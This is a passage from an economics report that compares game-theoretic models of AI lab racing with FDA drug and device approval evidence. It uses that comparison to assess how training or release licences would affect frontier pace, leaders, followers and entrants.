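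If the risk from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a truce in which both keep level with safety. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between these cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and the risk is 0.9, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A leader that expects its follower to race forever earns slightly more by racing too. If it expects a truce once the follower catches up, it slows down and waits.

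The follower's progress helps sustain this truce. Fudenberg and Koh note that waiting becomes less attractive to the leader when the follower slows down. Suppose a licence stops the follower permanently and the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The leader's profit then grows at the full rate *α*, with no rival's progress to offset it, so the leader races at any risk below (1 − *g*)*α*. That includes the whole middle range, where two active firms could have kept a truce.

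*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, reaches the opposite result, with rivals pushing the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would. The main difference is that a firm in this model can never restart once it stops. It cannot threaten to resume the race, so its rival has no reason to show more restraint than a monopolist. Real labs can restart a training programme, so the later model is more realistic on this point. The earlier model also reveals little about pace, because every firm moves at the same speed until it stops.

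A release licence could make a truce harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm's internal progress stays hidden until deployment, a longer delay between progress and deployment makes cheating more attractive. With *g* = 0.5, a firm that secretly races for six months gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival can respond. A long official review would extend that hidden period unless the regulator told rivals how capable the model under review was.

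### A secure leader and a threatened one

Economists have long debated whether monopolists innovate less. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a secure monopolist's new product partly replaces the profits from its existing one. Suppose a leader earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $14 billion from a better one. If nobody else can build the better model, the leader gains only $4 billion a year by building it.

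In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed a monopolist threatened by an entrant. Suppose the leading AI developer would earn $14 billion if it built a better model first. If an entrant built it first, the leader would earn $5 billion and the entrant $6 billion. Getting there first is then worth $9 billion to the leader but only $6 billion to the entrant, so the leader will outspend the entrant to keep it out. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum showed that the entrant can instead outspend the leader when the date of a breakthrough is uncertain and the breakthrough is large enough to make the old product worthless.

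Arrow's model and Gilbert and Newbery's are often contrasted, but both imply that a licence that removes the threat from rivals entirely cuts the value of moving quickly from $9 billion to $4 billion. A licence that only makes the threat less likely reduces the incentive by less. A weaker incentive slows development only if the leader was spending less than it could. A leader short of chips might run the same experiments whether moving quickly is worth $4 billion or $9 billion.

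In a 2005 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, a firm's incentive to innovate depends on how far it is ahead of or behind its rival. Equally advanced firms innovate to escape competition, while a firm that falls behind may be discouraged if fierce competition would leave it little profit after catching up. The model predicts that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, and patents by British firms between 1973 and 1994 fit that pattern. In the model, delaying a close rival would lead the leader to ease off. But the model assumes that a leader cannot get more than one step ahead, because its rival automatically learns the older technology. An AI developer that can extend its lead has more reason to keep innovating.

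### Three kinds of licence

The models give these predictions for the speed of the frontier:

| Model | Licence deters distant entrants | Licence delays the second-placed lab | Licence binds all labs equally | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Slower, or slightly faster if each lab's danger is fixed | Barely slower | Much slower if it limits research | How the danger divides among labs |
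| Armstrong and colleagues | No change | Slower | Slower if it demands more safety than the leader would choose | The leader trades its lead for safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Not covered (two firms only) | Possibly faster | Slower if it limits speed | Whether labs expect a truce |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Slower | Slower if the delay is credible | Slower | Speed and safety compete for resources |
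| Arrow | No change while followers remain | Slower only if the leader becomes secure | Incentives unchanged | New products replace the leader's own profits |
| Gilbert and Newbery | No change while followers remain | Still fast if the second lab could win | Incentives unchanged | Someone else could get there first |
| Aghion and colleagues | Little change | Slower | Still a close race | A leader cannot extend its lead |

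Deterring distant entrants probably has little effect on the leader in the short run. In Gan's contest, a lab that would arrive four years after a given rival has a less than 3 per cent chance of beating it, so removing the later lab hardly changes the other labs' decisions. The predictions of a slower frontier come from removing labs as strong as the others. Over a longer period, a licence might affect the leader by preventing an entrant from becoming a close follower.

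How much the leader slows when the second-placed lab is delayed depends largely on the third lab. If the third lab is almost as close, it becomes the rival the leader must beat, and the delay achieves very little. With no close third, Armstrong and colleagues and Aghion and colleagues both predict a slower leader, while Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the leader might abandon a truce, which matters only if a truce was likely. Requiring release licences only of followers could also bring the leader's releases forward. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, firms sometimes delay entry to learn from a rival's experiments. A leader whose followers could not release anything would have nobody to learn from, and so less reason to wait.

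A licence that binds everyone equally slows the frontier most reliably, but only if it restricts development itself. An equal wait preserves every head start and leaves the labs as keen to beat each other as before. A safety requirement can speed them up. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, the risk falls from 75 per cent to 54 per cent, but the labs raise their research share from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. By the arrival formula, they finish in about 16 months instead of 18. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, will not slow the race.

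The labs in that calculation take all the extra compute from serving customers, whose payments are not included in the model. A developer that needs those payments to fund its next training run would have to take some of the compute from research instead, so a demanding safety condition might still slow it.

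## Studies of drug approval times: which firms wait longest

A release licence gives the leader more time alone on the market if its review is shorter than the follower's, and less if its review is longer. There is little data on this for AI, but a lot for medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 10,000 applications for new drugs between 1950 and 2004, and researchers have used its records to work out which firms wait longest.

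### How the FDA reviews a drug, and how researchers time it

A company usually tests a new drug in three phases of trials, which grow from a few dozen people to as many as 3,000. It then sends the FDA an application with the results and details of the drug's chemistry, manufacture and labelling. Stern (2014) explains in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* that the required contents are specific and much the same for every drug. Specialist teams review the application and may ask for more information before the agency decides.

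The main studies count the months from application to approval, so their results cover only the regulator's delay. They leave out the trials beforehand, which traditionally take up more than half of a drug's time to market, according to *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004). They also leave out the cost of that testing, which Carpenter and Ezell consider a larger burden than the regulator's delay.

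A simple average of these waits can mislead because it leaves out drugs that haven't been approved yet. Suppose a small firm submits six drugs. The FDA approves three of them after 10, 12 and 14 months, and the other three are still waiting after 30. The average for the approved drugs is only 12 months, which understates how long the firm waits. Duration analysis also counts the other three, as waits of at least 30 months. It estimates the chance that a pending application will be approved in the next month, and how that chance varies with the firm, the disease and the drug.

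The method works best when the unfinished cases are otherwise like the finished ones. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues admit that this isn't true of drugs, because the unapproved ones are generally worse. Many other studies include only approved drugs, which avoids that problem but leaves out the firms that never won approval.

### Why a neutral regulator might approve established firms sooner

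Large drug companies have long received faster approvals than small ones, and many scholars took this as evidence of regulatory capture. In a mathematical model, Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed that a regulator that favours no producer could create the same pattern. (This is the Carpenter who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*)

The regulator in the model learns how dangerous a drug is from test results that arrive over time. Approving a harmful drug would permanently damage the regulator's reputation, while delay angers the patients who want the drug. The regulator approves the drug once its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is lower when the regulator is less sure of its estimate, because waiting is worth more when there is more to learn.

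Let *s* be the regulator's uncertainty about the danger at the start, measured as a variance, and let *v* be the variance of one month's evidence. After *t* months the remaining uncertainty is

1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*v*)

A product's danger depends partly on the product and partly on how careful the firm is. Suppose each part has a variance of 1, and *v* is 6. For a firm that officials know thoroughly, only the first part is uncertain, so *s* is 1. For a newcomer, both parts are uncertain, so *s* is 2. After three months, the newcomer's variance has fallen to 1/(1/2 + 3/6) = 1, the same as the established firm's at the start.

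Carpenter proves that among equally safe firms, those with more past applications can expect shorter waits. If the review is fairly short, this advantage can outweigh a slightly worse than average safety record, because officials know what to expect from the firm.

In the model, the regulator also approves the first drug for a disease faster, because patients with no treatment put the most pressure on it. Suppose that 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures 60 per cent of those still uncured. The first drug cures 60,000 people, the second 24,000 and the third 9,600. The regulator gains less from each successive approval, so it takes longer, with the biggest change between the first drug and the second. Even a second drug that cured 90 per cent would help only 36,000 more people, so it could wait longer than the less effective first drug. But if the first drug cured only 10 per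 cent, a second that cured 90 per cent would help 81,000 people, and the regulator would approve it faster than the first.

If familiarity explains larger firms' advantage, that advantage should shrink when researchers compare firms with similar records of past applications. If patients explain the early advantage, it should depend more on the disease than on the firm.

### Later drugs and smaller firms

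Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested the prediction about early drugs on 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. Using duration analysis, they found that later drugs for a disease waited longer for approval. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the order of entry added 3.6 months to its expected wait. On this scale, moving from first place to second counts as much as moving from tenth to twentieth.

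Stern's summary of the same paper gives a much smaller effect for moving from first to second, just over a week. That figure may assume that every place adds the same amount of time. The paper and the summary agree on the direction of the effect. The effect depended heavily on the disease but not on the firm, which favours the explanation based on patients over the one based on regulatory capture.

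First drugs may also be quicker because they matter more. David Dranove and David Meltzer found in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?* (1994) that companies developed more important drugs faster and the FDA approved them faster. Officials may also hold each new drug to the standard of the old ones. *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (University of Texas at Austin, 2020) describes Francisco Polidoro's study of 291 drugs approved over 35 years. More than half of new drugs took over 20 months to win approval when the FDA had more information about existing drugs for the same condition, compared with only 20 per cent when it had less. So knowing more about a type of product doesn't always speed up a review.

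Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues studied 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, including those the FDA had not approved. After 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40 per cent of applications from the largest firms but only 15 per cent of those from small ones. A firm with annual sales of $5.8 billion could expect to wait about two months less than one with $2.1 billion.

Much of this gap came from experience. Firms with six more past applications waited about three months less, and controlling for past applications cut the estimated effect of firm size by almost a third. Across their analyses, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues attribute 30 to 55 per cent of the large-firm advantage to familiarity, and as much as 70 per cent to familiarity and early entry together. They found no consistent support for explanations based on political influence.

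It is less clear whether the advantage lasted. *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (Olson, 1997) found that, in reviews from 1990 to 1992, firms that spent heavily on research and had a narrower range of products won approval faster. Olson's explanation is that reviewers use these traits to judge the firm's reputation or the quality of its application. Congress introduced fees for drug reviews in 1992, and Olson reports in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that the agency spent most of the money on hiring reviewers. Average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and Berndt, Gottschalk and Philipson attribute about two-thirds of the drop to the fee laws.

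In *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, Olson (2000) studied drugs approved from 1990 to 1995 and found that differences between firms mattered less to reviewers after the fees began. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues summarise a related paper by Olson as showing that the firm advantage had disappeared, but their own estimates of the effect of firm size are almost identical before and after 1992.

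Part of the disagreement may come from the unapproved drugs, because including them more than doubled the estimated effect of size. But Olson found differences between firms before the reform, so leaving those drugs out can't easily explain why the differences later faded. The short period after the reform is another possible reason. *Arbiter of science* (2012) examined 839 applications approved between 1990 and 2004 and found that firms with higher scientific status still got faster approvals. More reviewers probably made reviews more equal, but we can't assume they removed every advantage of being well known. Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues found that the advantage of being first for a disease didn't change with the fees.

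Small firms may also suffer more from wrong decisions. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and chooses how long to test it before applying. If a small firm applies after little testing, the regulator suspects that the firm couldn't afford more, and may reject a good product. A large firm can test cheaply, so the regulator is less suspicious of its quick applications and more likely to approve a bad product.

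The pattern reverses after long testing, because the regulator assumes that a small firm would have kept paying for tests only if the product was good, and wonders why the large firm didn't apply sooner. FDA data consistently supported the predictions about bad drugs that won approval. Wrongful rejections are harder to observe, so the claim that they fall on small firms after short testing depends mainly on the model.

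### Medical devices, where the first firm waits longest

Stern compared drugs with high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers and found the opposite pattern. The data cover FDA-approved products submitted from 1977 to 2007. For devices, "first" means the first in a product code, the FDA's label for a group of devices with a similar design and function.

| | New drugs | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
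| Products | 693 | 847 |
| Disease groups or product codes | 187 | 249 |
| Average wait | 23.5 months | 18.1 months |
| Average wait for the first product | 19.3 months | 21.5 months |
| Change in wait for each later place | about 2% longer | about 1% shorter |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the firm, the product type, the year, the firm's past approvals and whether the product qualified for a faster review. The gap for devices is largest between the first and second in a code, with the first spending 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review. Stern estimates that this delay costs the first firm about 8 per cent of the product's expected lifetime revenue.

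Stern's evidence suggests that the longer wait has more to do with a device's new product code than with officials needing time to understand a new technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it put some later models in new product codes because of design changes, such as using two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Officials knew the technology well by then, yet the first defibrillator in a new code still waited longer. Once Stern allowed for whether a device was in a new code, whether its technology was new did not help explain the wait any further.

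Stern then tested whether unclear requirements were to blame. Drug companies know roughly which trials the FDA expects, but device trials take many forms, and for most devices the agency doesn't say in advance how it will judge the results. In an extreme case Stern relays, a company thought in 2002 that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

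For nine types of device, the FDA published its criteria after it had already approved several products. It issued guidance on drug-coated stents, for example, in 2008, six years after the first application and after four approvals. Firms that applied after the criteria were published waited about 40 per cent (6.1 months) less. Some of the improvement may have come from experience reviewers had gained anyway. Still, together with the defibrillator result, this is good evidence that a lack of agreed criteria causes much of the first firm's delay.

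The delay also seems to affect who goes first. Among makers of heart devices, the share of firms short of money was 25 to 52 per cent lower among first entrants than among later ones. New kinds of moderate-risk device can use the De Novo pathway, which *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) describes as less burdensome than what such products would once have needed. So the penalty for being first depends partly on how the rules are designed.

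### What reconciles the two patterns

Stern attributes the difference between drugs and devices to two opposing effects on the first product's wait. The regulator speeds up the first product because nothing else meets the need, but it also spends time working out how to judge it. Other things being equal, the first product waits longer than the second if working out how to judge it adds more time than the regulator saves by speeding it up. This is the case for devices. The first drug waits less than the second because the rules already specify what a drug application must contain, so the regulator needs little time to work out how to judge it.

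In the earlier arithmetic for release dates, a leader that is *L* months ahead would then sell alone for *L* + *P* − *U* months. Suppose its lead is six months and *P* is half a month. It sells alone for four and a half months if officials need two months to devise new tests, and for six and a half if they already have suitable ones. Stern (2013) described the same contrast in medicine, where the order of review gives the first firm more time without rivals for drugs and less for devices.

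### Which AI developer would wait longest?

If officials have no agreed way to judge the new abilities of the leader's model, the device pattern should apply. The leader would wait longest, and followers would benefit from the tests officials developed on its model. If the regulator publishes criteria in advance, including for abilities no model yet has, the drug pattern becomes more likely and the leader keeps its head start.

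A more capable model doesn't necessarily need new criteria. One that only scores higher on existing tests is like an improved defibrillator in an old product code. The first model that can do most AI research by itself, or that passes every existing test so easily that the results are uninformative, is more like the first device in a new code. The leader would therefore probably face extra delay at a few such points, not with every release.

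An entrant's model may be similar to ones that officials have already approved, but officials don't know the firm. An established follower has both a familiar name and a familiar kind of model, so it should wait least. The entrant should wait longer than the leader if officials find a new company harder to judge than a new ability, but the medical studies can't show whether they do.

Under a training licence, officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, so *U* might be larger still. The delay would then slow frontier development as well as reduce the leader's head start with customers.

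The comparison with medicine has weaknesses beyond the difference in timescale. A device company can be first in one product code without leading its industry, and may be tenth in another code, whereas the same few AI developers would bring the regulator nearly every new capability. The regulator would soon know those developers well, which might offset part of the delay.

*P* is hard to guess for AI. Desperate patients press for approval of the first drug for a fatal disease, but most customers waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one. That suggests a small *P* and a longer wait for the leader. But a government that fears falling behind a foreign rival might rush its leading company's model through review.

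Polidoro's result gives reason to doubt the follower's supposed advantage. Officials who have seen strong safeguards on the leader's model may demand the same from all later applicants, and a follower without them could wait longer than the leader did.

The studies probably also understate the trouble entrants would have. Stern counted only products that the FDA eventually approved, as did Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues. In the data that included unapproved drugs, about a quarter of small firms' applications never succeeded, and even those data leave out firms that gave up before applying.

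## Studies of drug regulation, entry and innovation

A company that expects drug approval to be expensive may never start a project, or may stay out of the industry. Economists have studied this effect mainly through a 1962 US law that made it much harder to get new drugs approved.

### What changed in 1962

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed period. This system was closer to a power to block than to a full licence. Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that reviews took seven months on average, and that by the end of the 1950s the industry was introducing a record 50 or more new drugs a year.

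Then thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused birth defects in Europe while the FDA was still reviewing it. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2007) describes these as largely the rules that still operate. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, usually by comparing it with a placebo in controlled trials. They also had to give the FDA a research plan before testing a drug on people. This requirement is a little like a licence to train an AI model, because it applies before there is a finished product. The amendments also removed the FDA's review deadline, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because the agency had not responded in time. The average approval time rose to about 27 months after 1967.

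### How far innovation fell

Companies introduced 233 new drugs (compounds that nobody had sold before) in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known estimate of how much the amendments contributed to this decline. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict the number of new drugs from the demand for medicine, then forecast how many would have appeared without the amendments. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives the forecast as 41 a year, compared with an actual 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments and concluded that they harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

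One weakness of this method is that the gap also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. The discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easier research opportunities. Toxicology had become more thorough and more expensive, and companies might have adopted the new tests anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies wary of new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that this wariness would have reduced the number of new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

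The FDA also objected that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant and that the flow of significant ones had stayed about the same. If so, the amendments hardly slowed major medical advances. But the experts whose ratings Peltzman examined classed fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs as ineffective, both before and after 1962. New drugs' share of all prescription drug sales also fell from 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent, about as steeply as their number, which is hard to explain if companies had dropped only unimportant drugs. Sales are a rough measure of importance, however, because a drug for a rare disease can matter a great deal and sell little.

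To separate the law from the other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. Britain had a strong drug industry, access to the same science and direct experience of thalidomide, but it did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. The comparison uses drugs discovered and introduced in each country, divided by what its industry had spent on research about five years earlier:

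| Period | New US drugs per $100 million of research | New British drugs per $100 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity, calculated in 1963 dollars, fell by a factor of six in the United States and three in Britain. If the other causes affected both countries equally, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of about two. A fuller statistical analysis estimated this factor at between 1.8 and 2.3. The timing also fits this explanation. American productivity dropped suddenly after 1962, while British productivity declined more steadily until Britain tightened its rules in 1971, and then fell faster than American productivity.

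This comparison is much better evidence than Peltzman's forecast, though it has only two years of British data from before 1962. It may understate the amendments' effect, because Britain also introduced a safety review in 1963 and British companies that hoped to sell in America had to meet American rules. It would overstate the effect if research opportunities ran out faster in America, or if anything else unrelated to regulation hurt American companies more.

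The 1962 amendments probably slowed the whole field, including its leading firms. How far this applies to AI depends on what a licence would require. Much of the new burden in 1962 came from having to prove that drugs worked, whereas the AI proposals are mainly about danger. The evidence of a slowdown is weaker for rules that covered only safety. American drug innovation flourished for two decades under the 1938 safety law. Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in British productivity from the 1963 safety review, but they estimated a fall of about 30 per cent, and an effect of that size could easily go undetected in eleven years of data.

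### Which firms lost most

The number of new drugs could have fallen equally at every company. Grabowski and Vernon looked at who was introducing them:

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that introduced a new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Sales of new drugs in their first three years | $1,220 million | $739 million | $727 million |
| Share of those sales going to the four largest firms | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
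| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The number of firms with a new drug, in the first row, would have fallen even if the law had affected all firms alike, because there were only a third as many new drugs. The third row is stronger evidence that the law affected firms differently, because the four largest firms' share of innovation doubled while their share of the whole market stayed the same.

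Judging roughly from these figures, the largest firms also lost ground as innovators, but much less than the others did. Sales of new drugs from the four largest firms rose from about $293 million to $354 million, but the market grew faster, so these drugs fell from about 4.8 per cent of all drug sales to 2.7 per cent. Sales of new drugs from all other firms fell by 60 per cent, from $927 million to $373 million. The four largest firms' share of new-drug sales doubled only in the last period, and a few very successful drugs could account for much of that increase.

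Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared large and small firms directly, again using British productivity trends to allow for causes other than the FDA. Small American firms (by research spending) suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms had a moderate decline but apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than enough to offset it. The British comparison accounts for causes common to both countries, but if small American firms were struggling for an unrelated reason that didn't affect British firms, Thomas would still have attributed their decline to the FDA.

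In Thomas's study, the largest drug companies earned more but also invented less for each dollar of research. Critics of licensing often treat the leading AI developer's profit as a sign that the rule does not hold it back, but the drug result suggests that a company can become more profitable even as its research slows. A government that used licensing to slow the leader could therefore succeed and also increase the leader's profit.

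Large companies could also reduce the burden by testing and selling drugs abroad first. Two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs that reached Britain in 1960–62 had gone on sale in the United States first, compared with 29 per cent in 1972–74. A study of 15 large American firms found that they began nearly all their human testing at home before 1966, but tested about half of their new compounds abroad first in 1974. Grabowski and Vernon argue that multinationals could earn money and learn from foreign patients while they waited for the FDA, whereas a purely domestic firm would have had to find a foreign partner and share the proceeds. If the United States required a licence to release frontier models, a developer with customers in many countries could similarly release its models abroad first, unless the law also covered foreign releases.

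### How small firms came back as inventors

High fixed costs have not shut small firms out of the drug industry. Danzon and Keuffel cite estimates that the average cost of developing an approved drug, including failures and the cost of capital, rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $802 million in the 1990s. Yet thousands of small firms entered the industry in the two decades before 2007.

Small firms now discover most new drugs. IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S* (2025) found that companies with research spending below $200 million and revenue below $500 million a year originated 65 per cent of the new drugs launched worldwide from 2020 to 2024, or 58 per cent excluding those launched only in China. Their share was 43.5 per cent in 2005–09. Small and medium-sized companies also create most of the drugs that use a new mechanism rather than varying an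 existing one. *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022* found that they created 62 per cent of such drugs approved by the FDA in 2019–22, up from 49 per cent in 2011–14.

The exact share depends on the definition. *Provenance and Clinical Benefit of Medicines Introduced to the French Market* traced the origins of 632 medicines introduced between 2008 and 2018 and attributed only 16 per cent to biotechnology companies, 55 per cent to the pharmaceutical industry and 18 per cent to universities. The study classified inventors by type, not size, so the "industry" share may include small conventional drug companies. The 632 medicines also include new combinations of old drugs.

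Discovering a drug is different from taking it through the regulator. Small companies filed the FDA application for 46 per cent of the new drugs launched in the United States in 2020–24. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* reports that large companies hold 56 per cent of FDA approvals for rare-disease drugs, which have their own incentives, and small companies hold 30 per cent. Small companies that reach the market alone often do not stay independent. IQVIA Institute followed 176 such companies that had launched a new drug in the United States over ten years. Larger companies later bought 58 of them, another 21 licensed their drug to a larger company, and 69 kept their drug and carried on.

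Typically, a small company finds a promising compound and runs the early tests, and a large one pays for the late trials and deals with the regulator. The small company can then rely on the large one's experience with the FDA instead of building its own. This reduces the effect of a costly licence on invention but does much less for competition, because many of the inventors become part of the companies they might have challenged.

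### Could AI start-ups do the same?

For this trade to work, the inventor needs something it can transfer and the buyer needs to be able to judge its value. Patents let drug inventors show a compound to buyers without losing the rights to it. To deal with the difficulty of judging value, companies rely on published data, registered trials and contracts that pay out as the drug passes each stage. The trade seems to work well on average. *Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Liberatore and Riccaboni, 2026) cites an estimate that 27 per cent of the compounds that the largest drug companies licensed from others succeeded in trials, compared with 16 per cent of those they had discovered themselves.

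The trade works less well for the most original projects. Liberatore and Riccaboni find that the market prices incremental drugs sensibly, with lower returns balancing higher success rates, but that this doesn't hold for novel drugs because buyers have little to compare them with. Inexperienced inventors also accept substantially discounted payments in their first partnership with a large company.

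AI has a partial equivalent. A start-up can invent a better training method, demonstrate it on a small model and sell itself to a developer with the chips and compliance staff. But a training method is harder to sell than a molecule, because a buyer who understands it can often use it without paying, and because an improvement that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

The expensive stage also comes later in drug development than in frontier AI. A biotechnology company can identify a compound fairly cheaply and then look for a partner to fund the late trials. A frontier model costs a great deal to train before anyone can test what it does, so a start-up without capital has no finished model to offer a partner. A training licence would add costs before the start-up had a model to show, whereas a release licence would add them afterwards, when it might find a partner fairly easily.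 If start-ups sold their inventions to licensed developers, their difficulties might do little to slow progress at the frontier, but the leader would face fewer new rivals.

### A cheap route for copies

Drug law requires less evidence from companies that copy an approved drug than from the company that first developed it. Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wants to sell a generic copy of an approved drug can file an abbreviated application. It must show that its product has the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it in the same way. It doesn't have to repeat the trials, because the FDA relies on the first company's evidence that the drug is safe and works. Lietzan (2016) estimates in *The Myths of Data Exclusivity* that a full application may cost more than $1 billion to prepare and an abbreviated one no more than a few million.

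If copies could use this route immediately, few companies would want to pay for the first trials. The law therefore makes copiers wait:

| Original product | When the cheap route opens |
|---|---|
| Drug with a new active ingredient | Copiers may apply after 5 years, or after 4 if they challenge a patent |
| Other drugs that needed a full application | The FDA may approve copies after 3 years |
| Biological medicine, such as an engineered protein | The FDA may approve close copies after 12 years |

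Lietzan argues that every company faces the same burden during this period, usually called data exclusivity, because a rival may apply at any time if it runs its own trials, subject to patents. Lietzan therefore rejects the common view that the period gives the first company a monopoly. Once the period ends, followers face a much lighter burden than the first company did.

The difference in cost between a full drug application and an abbreviated one is even larger than the hundredfold difference between the leader's and the entrant's budgets in the earlier example. Drug law makes the innovator pay for the evidence and is then designed to speed up the drug's spread. Generics filled 19 per cent of American prescriptions in 1984 and now fill about 90 per cent.

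Patents often delay copies for longer than the exclusivity period does. *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (Durvasula and Ouellette, 2026) compares two drugs for lung disease. The asthma drug Singulair had one patent, and the FDA approved a generic on the day it expired, 14 years after approving the original. Esbriet had 20 patents that could have protected it for nearly 19 years, but a challenger's generic reached the market after eight. Companies now get many more patents for each drug, and generic makers challenge more of them, partly because the first successful challenger gets 180 days without other generic competitors. On average, these two trends have offset each other, so the time before generic competition has stayed about the same.

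An AI licence could copy this design by letting a follower rely on tests the leader had already paid for. But the FDA can check that two pills deliver the same compound, whereas two AI models with equal scores may behave very differently on untested tasks. The closest equivalent to a generic drug would be an unmodified copy of an already licensed open-weight model, offered by another company.

The waiting period would also have to be far shorter. With five years of exclusivity, a follower six months behind would always face the full burden, and the model would be obsolete by the time the easier route opened. To help close followers, the period would have to be shorter than the leader's lead, which would leave the leader little reward for going first.

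### What happens when copying gets easier

The cheap route, a generic application, was slow for a long time. In 2015 the median application took 42 months, so a company that applied right after the five-year wait could have expected approval about eight and a half years after the original drug's. About a quarter of generic markets had only one approved generic.

In 2017 a new FDA commissioner made competition a priority, and Congress told the agency to put drugs with few competitors first. Mulligan used this change to study barriers to entry separately from their role in protecting patients from useless drugs, since doctors already had years of experience with the original drugs. Generic approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before the change to 73 in the two years after it. Retail drug prices had risen 3.7 per cent faster than other prices before the change, but rose 1.5 per cent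 more slowly after it.

Other factors may explain part of the fall in prices. Enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, also dropped, and Mulligan notes that this tends to lower prices. Relative prices fell by a further 5.1 per cent in the following two years even though approvals had slowed to 61 a month, perhaps because the earlier entrants were still pushing prices down.

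Easier copying reduces the reward for inventing a drug. In the journal version, Mulligan (2022) concludes from a model of the industry that this discourages innovation, but that consumers gain more from competition than they lose. *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a blog post about the paper, explains that the first generic can leave society worse off because it takes revenue from the inventor without cutting prices much, while later generics bring the savings. The same price pattern appears in FDA figures, where a lone generic sold for only 6 per cent less than the brand, but the discount was 48 per cent with two approved generics and 56 per cent with three.

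The FDA's earlier delays in approving generic drugs had also protected the companies already selling them. Teva held about 1,600 of the roughly 10,000 generic approvals. When its share price crashed in the summer of 2017, its chief executive blamed greater competition from the FDA's faster approvals. In AI, a slow review for later applicants could similarly protect an established follower from the companies behind it, while doing little for the leader.

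### Longer reviews and fewer projects

*Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, examines how strongly companies react to the length of the review itself. It compares diseases instead of years, using the time the FDA took to review 171 drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and the number of drugs in development for each disease in 2006. Diseases whose reviews had taken three months longer had, on average, one fewer drug in development. That is a substantial difference, since the data contained 4,621 drugs in development across 721 disease categories, or about six per category.

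A scientifically difficult disease could both slow the FDA down and deter companies, even if the delay itself deterred no one. Chorniy and colleagues tried to account for this by using the length of the FDA's paperwork on each drug as a measure of how complex the evidence was. They also adjusted for how many people each disease harms and how much money its treatments earn. This helps, but paperwork is an imperfect measure of scientific difficulty, and the result is still a correlation.

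Evidence suggests that the largest firms react less strongly. Chorniy and colleagues describe an earlier study, by John Vernon and others, of seven large drug companies in the 1990s. It found that a 10 per cent cut in approval times was associated with only 0.9 to 1.7 per cent more research spending. The estimate is rough because it is based on nine observations.

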